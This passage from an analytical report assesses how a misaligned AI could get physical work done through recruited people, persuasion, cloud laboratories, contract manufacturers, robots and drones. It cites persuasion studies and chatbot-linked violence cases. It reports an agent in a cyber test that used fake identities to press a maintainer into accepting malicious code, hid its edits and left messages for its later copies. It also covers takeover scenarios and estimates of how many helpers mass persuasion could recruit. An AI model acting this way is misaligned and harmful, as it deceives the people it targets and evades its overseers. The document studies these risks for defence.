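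An AI's threats would also be weaker than those of a Swedish gang, which can send someone to the home of a teenager who takes the gun and disappears. Recruits rarely know who they are dealing with, so some might believe an AI on Telegram that claimed it could do the same. The bluff would fail once a recruit tested it and nothing happened, unless the AI had already hired someone willing to carry out the threat.

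Some of the most capable recruits care less about money than others do. ICCT identified 26 people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, nearly all of whom knew they were working for Russian intelligence. They tended to take on more sophisticated attacks, usually accepted payment, and in some cases approached the Russians themselves. People are unlikely to volunteer like this for an AI with no cause of its own, but a handler can also appeal to someone else's cause. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house they wanted burned. The claim required no state resources, and an AI could have written the same message.

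## Can AI persuade people to act without pay?

An AI attacker that can persuade people to help doesn't have to pay them, and a convinced helper may accept risks that a hired one would refuse. Experiments on tens of thousands of people show that AI can change opinions. Getting someone to make a sacrifice or commit a crime is much harder, and far fewer researchers have tested it.

### Changing opinions

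The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

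Giving the models personal information about the people they talked to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked better. Extra training made a model small enough to run on a personal computer at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. An attacker could therefore use a persuasive model without any company seeing the conversations.

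*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It lost its advantage over experts when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, so it seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

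Strong loyalties may be harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

All these figures measure attitudes. Someone whose answer to a question about taxes moves from 40 to 50 has not yet acted on that change and may never do so.

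### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 14,779 British adults talked to an AI. Most of them talked to one that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. They counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

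The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many signatures it got. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An attacker who wants people to act may therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to argue with opponents.

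AI can also get people to give up a little money. In the comparison with human experts, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An attacker might therefore have to get the person to act soon after the conversation, or keep talking to them until they do.

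Signing a petition takes a few minutes and carries no risk of prison. Margarita Leib and colleagues studied behavior a little closer to crime in an experiment published in 2024, in which people could earn more by lying about the roll of a die. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, and it worked equally well whether a person or an AI had written it, even when participants knew which. But the lies were small, and participants made money from them.

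In a few real cases, people have made larger sacrifices for an AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said it had asked for a lawyer, so he found one for it. He made his claims public, and Google fired him. Lemoine was well paid and interested in the subject, and he believed he was doing something good. The case suggests that an AI can get a person it happens to impress to make sacrifices for it, but it provides little evidence about whether that person would hurt anyone.

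### Taking orders from a machine

People can follow orders they disagree with. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, a scientist told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. In the best-known version, 65% of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Researchers have since put robots in the scientist's place. In a Polish version of Milgram's experiment from 2023, 90% of participants pressed all ten shock buttons when a humanoid robot told them to, about the same share as with a person. In 2013, a Canadian team gave people a tedious task instead, renaming thousands of computer files by hand. After 80 minutes, 46% were still obeying a small robot, compared with 86% for a human experimenter. Both studies were small, and their results conflict on whether a robot has as much authority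 as a person.

The studies agree that many people will obey a machine in a laboratory. But the participants had come to a university and could reasonably assume that somebody responsible had approved the experiment and would step in if it went wrong. Their obedience is therefore better evidence about an AI that an employer has put in charge of staff than about an unknown AI that contacts a stranger.

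Distance also weakens authority. When Milgram's scientist gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers gave the maximum shock. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and told him they were following instructions. A software agent would usually give orders from a distance too, and would have the same trouble telling whether people had carried them out.

### Chatbots and violent plans

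The clearest criminal case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, a young Englishman who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In December 2021 he created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika, and they exchanged more than 5,000 messages. In the replies Krook quotes, Sarai answered "I'm impressed" when Chail said he was an assassin, called his plan to kill the queen "very wise" and assured him that he could carry it out. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him there.

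Chail pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail, who had a mental illness, already had a target and a motive before he started talking to Sarai, and had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was pursuing an aim of its own.

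A lawsuit against Google makes a much stronger claim. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that Joel Gavalas filed it in federal court in California on 4 March 2026, after the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. Jonathan first used Google's Gemini chatbot for ordinary tasks such as writing help. The complaint, which the Miami Herald quotes, alleges that Gemini convinced him that it was conscious and in love with him, and that he had to lead a war to free it.

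The complaint also alleges that Gemini sent Gavalas on a mission near Miami International Airport in September 2025. The mission was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses, according to *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026). The complaint says Gavalas drove for 90 minutes to get there, but gave up when the truck he was expecting did not arrive. He killed himself a few days later. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

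If the complaint is accurate, a chatbot persuaded a man to set out on a mass-casualty attack that he had not thought of himself. That would be more worrying than the Chail case. But the complaint is the father's account, not a court's finding, and even by that account the plan failed because it relied on a truck that did not exist or did not come. A competent AI attacker would presumably choose a real target, but a delusional person might still be an unreliable helper.

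In another suit, from December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of contributing to her death. Her son killed her and himself in Connecticut that August, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. It does not allege that the chatbot gave him a mission, as the Gavalas complaint does.

Such cases are weak evidence of how often chatbots cause violence. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would have become violent anyway. Lawyers and reporters also have little reason to look for people whom a chatbot talked out of an attack.

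### The software maintainer who said no

In July 2026 an AI tried to manipulate a real person without anyone telling it to. AISI was testing models on a cyber range, where the models had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those 10 runs, out of the 43 it was tested in.

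In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. To succeed, it needed approval from a maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looked after the project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to other people, hoping they would run them. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened one suspicious file, but in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the agent nearly succeeded.

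The agent may not have understood that its targets were real, since it referred to them as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation and adding notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even though, when asked separately, it usually said that this would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "do not attack" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked after giving the same answer.

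These results concern what an AI might try, not whether people would give in. The one attempt in the July test failed, but the target's job included checking code from strangers. Anthropic describes a similar case outside a test. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, but he didn't.

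The same approach has worked for a more patient attacker. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a small program that many Linux systems rely on. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow, and he gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden way into affected computers, which an engineer noticed by chance before it spread widely. Most experts suspect that a state was behind the attack. It took more than two years of friendly contributions to one project, but an AI could do the same for a hundred projects at once.

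### Looking for one volunteer in ten million

Jia Tan and Mythos 5 both needed the help of a particular person. An attacker that can use anyone's help has a much easier task, because it can ignore everyone who says no. Suppose an AI system with a billion users could get one in ten million of them to carry out a harmful act. This invented rate is too low for any ordinary experiment to detect, but 100 people would still carry out the act.

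Most of the 100 would probably be of little use. If *N* is the number of users and *r* is the share who agree, the number of useful helpers is

*U* = *N* × *r* × *a* × *f* × *g*,

where *a* is the share of recruits who are able to do the job, *f* is the share of those who go through with it, and *g* is the share of those who live in the right place. If one in ten is able, half of these are reliable and one in 20 of the remainder is close enough, *U* is 0.25. The attacker would most likely have nobody. If the act could take place anywhere, the last factor would disappear and the attacker would have five people, though they would be scattered around the world and unable to work together easily.

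A person who is isolated and out of touch with reality may be easier to recruit than most people, but worse at following a plan. Chail got into the castle grounds but surrendered to police there, and Gavalas reportedly turned back.

Persuasion that has little effect on the average person can still greatly increase the number of recruits an attacker finds by searching a large population. Suppose that willingness to commit the act follows a bell curve, and that only people at least 5.2 standard deviations above the average, about one in ten million, would agree. In the second petition study, the AI raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. If a conversation raised willingness to commit the act by the same amount, about 2.2 people in ten million would agree, and the 100 recruits would become 220. The chance of persuading someone the attacker had picked in advance would still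 be practically zero. Nobody knows whether extreme willingness follows a bell curve, so these figures are only an illustration.

The attacker would also have to find its volunteers. Users tell chatbots about their anger, loneliness and beliefs, so an AI could identify likely candidates before suggesting anything. But even a good clue would leave too many people to choose from. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 700,000 out of a billion. Most people with such conditions never hurt anyone. Even if all 100 recruits were in this group, the AI would have to sound out about 7,000 people for each recruit it found. Longer conversations could narrow the field, but any of these people might save the messages or show them to a relative, and the company running the system could search its records for similar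 messages.

Few attackers would have a billion users, but a misaligned model inside a popular chatbot would. A chatbot does not normally carry what it learns from one user into its conversations with another, so the model's copies would have to pursue the same aim separately or find a way to communicate. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An AI outside the big companies would have to reach strangers through email and social media, where platforms try to block fake accounts and most people ignore unexpected messages. In both the petition study and the comparison with human experts, the researchers paid participants to have the conversation, and they doubt that many people would finish one without pay.

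Some of the volunteers would have attacked somebody without help from AI, so recruiting them doesn't add to the number of attacks. The AI could, however, help them plan better, choose a more dangerous target or attack on the same date. Searching for volunteers is also of little use when the plan depends on access that only a few people have. An AI attacker that needs a technician at one particular laboratory may have only a dozen people to choose from, and would then have to persuade people who have probably never considered helping it.

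## Can laboratories and factories be worked by remote order?

An AI attacker that cannot recruit a laboratory technician might instead order from a company that employs technicians. Many firms make things to a customer's design and take orders through a website. The best-known argument for AI danger that relies on such firms is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022).

Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently powerful AI with enough access to the outside world could soon do without human infrastructure. In his example, the AI gets onto the internet and sends designs for biological molecules to companies that make them to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the molecules. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds better machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

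This plan still needs people, including the firm's staff, a courier and the person who does the mixing, but very few of them. None of them knows its purpose, and the plan needs them only once because the product reproduces by itself.

Nobody has built such a factory, and Yudkowsky presents it as the least a superhuman mind could do, not as a forecast. Critics used to reply that even a superintelligence might not be able to work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky notes that this objection became rarer after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing parts that assemble themselves into a working factory.

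The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares describes more ways an AI could act. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), AIs might first pay or blackmail people, then hack infrastructure, and eventually control machinery and robots. In the book's story, the AI, Sable, gets access to biology laboratories well before it invents microscopic factories.

The book also responds to the objection that new technology needs physical tests. According to Kraus, it predicts that a superintelligence would rely on simulations and existing data, leave wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster tools. An AI that needed fewer tests would depend less on other people's laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time but doubts that they would make such inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

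### What a customer can order

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely through software. They specify an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results come back as data. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, opened one to outside researchers in March 2026. It advertised access to more than 70 instruments through a web browser (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a starting price of $39 per run.

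A contract manufacturer makes goods to another company's design, as Foxconn does when it assembles iPhones for Apple. Smaller firms cut metal parts or produce circuit boards from drawings that customers upload. Contract research organisations run experiments for clients but rely more on people than robots.

The table shows roughly how machines and staff divide the work.

| Step | Cloud laboratory | Contract manufacturer |
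|---|---|---|
| Settle the order | Staff consult the customer | Software prices simple parts, and staff handle the rest |
| Write the machine instructions | Staff or the customer, increasingly with AI | Software, often with an engineer checking |
| Supply and load materials | Staff | Mostly staff |
| Do the work | Robots and instruments | Machines make parts, and people do much of the assembly |
| Deal with faults | Mostly staff | Mostly staff |
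| Deliver | Sends data | Ships goods |

Factories are easier to automate than laboratories because a factory machine can repeat one job thousands of times once somebody has set it up, while laboratory work keeps changing. The founder of a robotics startup says in Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* that "a lab is not a manufacturing line." *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that cloud laboratories are less suitable for experiments that need constant improvisation, custom-built apparatus or an expert's touch.

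Cloud laboratories are also rarer than some warnings suggest. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post written in the month of Ginkgo's launch, counts only a handful that outside customers can use. RAND had identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025, but the post's author thinks most serve only their own companies. Contracts with one provider reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software, and new customers usually have to work with its staff to get an experiment running. Ginkgo's $39 price suggests that standard experiments are becoming much cheaper to order, but it doesn't show what a new kind of experiment would cost.

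### GPT-5 designs the experiments

In the most detailed test so far, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how they asked the model to find a cheaper way of making a harmless green glowing protein without living cells. The process mixes many ingredients, and it is hard to predict which combination will work best. Each round had four steps:

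1. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for a batch of mixtures.
2. A program rejected any designs that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots combined the ingredients, kept the mixtures warm and measured how brightly they glowed.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next batch.

The system tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The cheapest made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 per gram. That recipe came from another laboratory, so the comparison does not show how well human scientists would have done with the same robots. Ginkgo's chief executive has been planning a contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models, according to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*.

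Smith and colleagues write that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. Their own account shows that people did rather more:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that the robots followed.
- When identical samples gave very different results, staff adjusted the stock solutions and tested them by hand.
- They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.
- They improved two of the main ingredients before the fourth round, and an outside company produced one of them in bulk.
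- They tested promising mixtures again by hand in small tubes, the format in which the $422 mixture achieved its cost.

Results improved sharply in the fourth round. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the staff, because GPT-5 was also given internet access, more data and the other laboratory's paper at that point. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work covered only one protein and that laboratories still need experienced operators.

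Smith and colleagues found basic flaws in only two of the 480 plates (trays of small samples) that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds. For one plate, it specified more ingredients than the volume allowed. Scientific American, apparently describing the same incident, reports that GPT-5 had set the amount of water below zero. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the tests anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Technicians who fix such errors could rescue an attacker's faulty plan, but people who check designs that closely may also notice a suspicious experiment.

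Each sample held only 20 microlitres, less than a drop. The robots made four copies of each mixture, so all 36,000 mixtures together would come to about three litres. A laboratory of this kind mostly produces knowledge, and a customer who wanted a large amount of a substance would still need a manufacturer.

### Fewer jobs for the staff

Later systems do some of the work that Ginkgo's staff did. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that edits a laboratory's instructions when a scientist asks it to in plain language. The agent can also submit the experiment and operate instruments directly.

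In October, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* ("AI agents complete closed-loop tests in a wet laboratory"; Zhang, 2026) described a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to revise its designs. The system keeps a digital model of the workbench, including the robot arm's position and the liquid in each container, and checks each plan against this model for problems such as collisions. At one point it seemed to have found a better molecule, but a comparison with control samples showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google still calls it a research prototype, and scientists review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot. In November, DeepTech reported that a University of Toronto team's AI had built a digital model of a laboratory and completed real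 chemistry experiments.

People are hardest to replace when something unexpected happens. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight. Work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The system then alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to solve the problem remotely. An AI might learn to do this remote work, since it happens on a screen, but a person or robot would still have to clean up a spill.

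The A-Lab also shows the risk of trusting an automated laboratory's results. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. An AI attacker working through somebody else's laboratory could make the same kind of mistake, with no outside scientists to correct it.

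Zhu and Cai regard laboratories as some of the clearest examples of language models acting on the physical world, but stress that the models work within limited sets of equipment, which engineers still have to build and connect. The US government is paying for a much larger laboratory, with 97 robots, which Ginkgo is due to finish by 2030.

### Who may order?

The post on cloud laboratories recommends that providers screen requests for hazardous features and confirm that customers are legitimate, under common rules that ideally apply worldwide. It compares these checks to those used by companies that make DNA to order. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the US government require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen orders, verify customers and report those who fail a legitimacy check.

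Export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods and knowledge abroad, can also apply to remote laboratory work. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) look at the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on items that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. They recommend that governments contact newer companies directly to explain the rules. They also judge that outside laboratory services would in most cases help with only certain steps of a weapons programme.

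An AI acting on its own would struggle to pass a serious customer check because it has no legal identity, business premises or history of legitimate research. A person behind it could supply some of these, but would risk being traced. The company that runs the AI can add its own check. OpenAI says the Ginkgo results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models.

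### Skilled hands that can ask questions

Remote ordering helps an attacker most at the stages of obtaining and making things. The employees who fill an order may be unwitting intermediaries, like the lorry drivers in Ukraine's drone attack, but they are much more skilled. They also have proper equipment and an employer who wants to satisfy the customer, so they are likely to be more reliable than strangers hired online.

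The same skills make employees harder to deceive. A chemist or an engineer may understand what a product could do, whereas somebody paid €9 to walk in circles in Porto has little reason to wonder why. Employees also have managers to consult and contracts that let them refuse. According to the post on cloud laboratories, providers are likely to ask about a customer's methods and goals. An AI may answer these questions very well, but each answer gives the provider another claim to verify.

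As with hiring spare workers, the risk of discovery grows with each order. If each order had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of raising a question the AI could not answer, 50 orders would have a 64% chance of raising at least one. The disagreement over physical tests therefore matters a great deal. An AI that could get an invention right the first time might need only one order, as in Yudkowsky's example. One that had to learn through repeated rounds of experiments, as GPT-5 did, would give the staff many more chances to become suspicious. Ordinary goods need no experiments, but few of them could kill many people without a lot of further work.

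Someone must also receive the goods and use them. Cloud laboratories normally return only data, and a contract manufacturer's job ends when the parcel is delivered. In most attacks, someone or something would then have to assemble the contents, take them to the victims and cause the harm. Yudkowsky's self-copying machines avoid this problem because they spread by themselves, as infectious diseases do. For most other attacks, remote ordering is far more useful to an attacker that already has a willing person at the delivery address.

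## What can robots, vehicles and drones do without people?

When an order placed remotely arrives, someone still has to unpack it and use the contents. A robot could do this if it were in the right building, able to do the work and under the attacker's control. Robots improved quickly in 2026, but most are still slow and clumsy at jobs that people have not set up for them. Drones and driverless cars are much more advanced. One reason, according to Alt and colleagues, is that driving safely mostly means avoiding collisions, while most other physical work requires contact with things.

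### Car parts, a toy piano and a dishwasher

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such a model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot's arms and hands. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled a humanoid robot that picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A second model tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

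Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) ("DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5"). At a 4% failure rate, the chance of 25 successful picks in a row is 0.96²⁵, or about 36%, if each pick is independent.

The same model's results on other jobs vary a lot. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) ("Google unveils its strongest robot model: 96% success in a Mercedes workshop") reports that the model picked up pastries with tongs in every attempt, compared with 5% for an earlier model. It folded trousers in only 40% of attempts, though the earlier model never succeeded. Results for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, were similarly uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot running it succeeded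 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in.

Google built these models for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models, the kind that write code and answer questions, could control a robot too. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model got five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then scored it on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

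OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra played the right tune on a toy piano, added numbers on an abacus and fitted a part onto a cart every time. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

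Tests on real robots give lower scores. The robotics company XDOF has models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra hits robot models hard again"). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of another real-robot test, the best language model fully finished one in ten. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model charges alone. The median job on RentAHuman paid $25, so an attacker with an ordinary errand would do better to hire a person.

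### Rehearsed jobs and unfamiliar places

The robot at Mercedes had several weeks of extra training for its job, according to its maker, Apptronik. That is normal in industry, where a company can spend weeks preparing a robot for a job it will do for years. The company also decides where the bins stand and how bright the lights are.

A robot that learns from examples picks up the regularities in them, including ones nobody meant to teach, such as the height of a table, and may fail when these change. Alt and colleagues note that even models trained on large and varied collections of robot data fail at new tasks that involve handling objects, and do worse with new objects and surroundings. The conditions in Artificial Analysis' test were only partly new, because the rooms were unfamiliar but the robot and the type of task were the same as in training.

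*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes tests in which several language models tried to walk a real four-legged robot once round an office corridor using only its camera. All of them failed, whatever help the researchers gave. Some walked the robot past the turning, and others treated the turn as complete when it was not. In other trials, one model walked the robot into a small rubbish bin and dragged the bin along for a couple of metres, and another headed for a glass door because the target was reflected in it. The models released in the autumn are better at navigation, but the perfect scores in Artificial Analysis' test come from simulated rooms and do not show that the models could manage the corridor.

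Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested could give one every few seconds. The usual solution is to let a separate, pretrained controller handle balance and joint movements while the language model decides where to go. The models did much better this way, and such controllers are widely available for commercial four-legged robots. Testing a language model by itself can therefore understate what it could do with a good controller.

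An AI model can recognise an object and still grip it badly. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* ("Upset at RoboColiseum: Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 and Gemini 4") describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. All four language models tested beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging spatial relationships, but lost to one of them at complex handling. The language models also did worse when the testers degraded the camera images.

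For an AI attacker, the difference between a robot's performance on rehearsed and unfamiliar work probably matters more than its average score. With a bench and someone to set it up, the attacker could control the layout and train a robot to work there. It could not practise in a stranger's building or a hacked plant without risking discovery.

### Can robots learn to use their hands?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the best-known case against robot hands in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Companies were training humanoids largely on videos of people doing things, and Brooks thinks the most important information missing from these videos is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In one experiment he describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to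 pick up and light a match, although their eyes and muscles worked normally. He argues that AI learned to handle speech and images because engineers had spent decades working out how to record them, and nobody has done the same for touch. In Samuel Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*, Brooks also rejects language models as a solution: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

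Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the main thing robots lack is data in general. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have nothing comparable to learn from. Videos do not record exact movements in three dimensions, and simulations are poor at predicting what happens when a hand touches an object. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, gives good data, but an hour of work produces only an hour of data. Even 10,000 robots working day and night would take ten years to record 100,000 years of experience. Goldberg advises using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, then letting them collect data while they work.

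The results of 2026 are some evidence against Brooks's view. A roboticist who designed a set of hard household challenges for humanoids expected that some, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. But a person first had to demonstrate each task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, which supports Goldberg's point that robots are short of data.

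General-purpose language models seem to overcome part of the shortage. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra can specify exactly where a robot's gripper should go, instead of leaving this to a specialised model, and that it briefly ranked ahead of purpose-built models at the top of one robot benchmark. In XDOF's test, Astra's successor tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks no AI had completed in that test before. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

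These models usually control robots by writing programs. According to Playground, models that are better at coding are mostly better at controlling robots too, though GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do much better than their coding scores predict. Playground suggests that the developers of those two models trained them specifically for robot use, but public results cannot confirm this. If models control robots well because they can write programs, they are partly automating the conventional engineering that Goldberg recommends.

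Brooks's claim that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics now looks wrong, but robots still lack human dexterity at human speed. A person can put a plate in a dishwasher in a few seconds without thinking. A doctoral student whom Williams interviewed said that Astra was too slow, and too poor at reacting to sudden changes, to take over robotics entirely. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so a robot relying on it would stop getting instructions if its connection failed.

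### Drones

Attack drones avoid most of these problems because they fly through open air and need no hands to do damage. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the New York Times in 2025 that drones were causing about 70% of casualties on both sides of the war. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year.

Most of these drones had human pilots. The pilot typically watches the drone's camera through goggles and steers it to the target. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone in the last part of the flight, so manufacturers have added software that keeps the drone on a target after the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A UN panel reported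 in 2021 that fighters in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that these had killed anyone on their own.

Software is also reducing the number of people each attack needs. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used a program from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. Soldiers choose the target area, and the drones coordinate their routes and the timing of the strike. A mission that would otherwise have taken nine people took three. Software like this could eventually do much of the work of the operators who flew Ukraine's drones against Russian air bases in June 2025.

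The table compares the work that people still do for attack drones and driverless taxis.

| Step | Attack drone in Ukraine | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Factory and workshop staff | Factory staff |
| Prepare | Soldiers fit the battery and the explosive | Depot staff clean, charge and inspect |
| Set off | Soldiers usually launch it | The car leaves by itself |
| Travel | A pilot, or software for part of the flight | Software, with advice from remote staff |
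| Choose where to go | Usually a person | The customer |
| Repair | People, if the drone survives | People |

Some civilian surveillance drones already launch, land and recharge from an automatic dock. Arming a drone is harder to automate, because it means handling explosives in the field, where mistakes can be fatal. It is also hard to disguise, because a person who fits an explosive to a drone knows roughly what the drone is for, unlike the drivers who carried Ukraine's drones across Russia.

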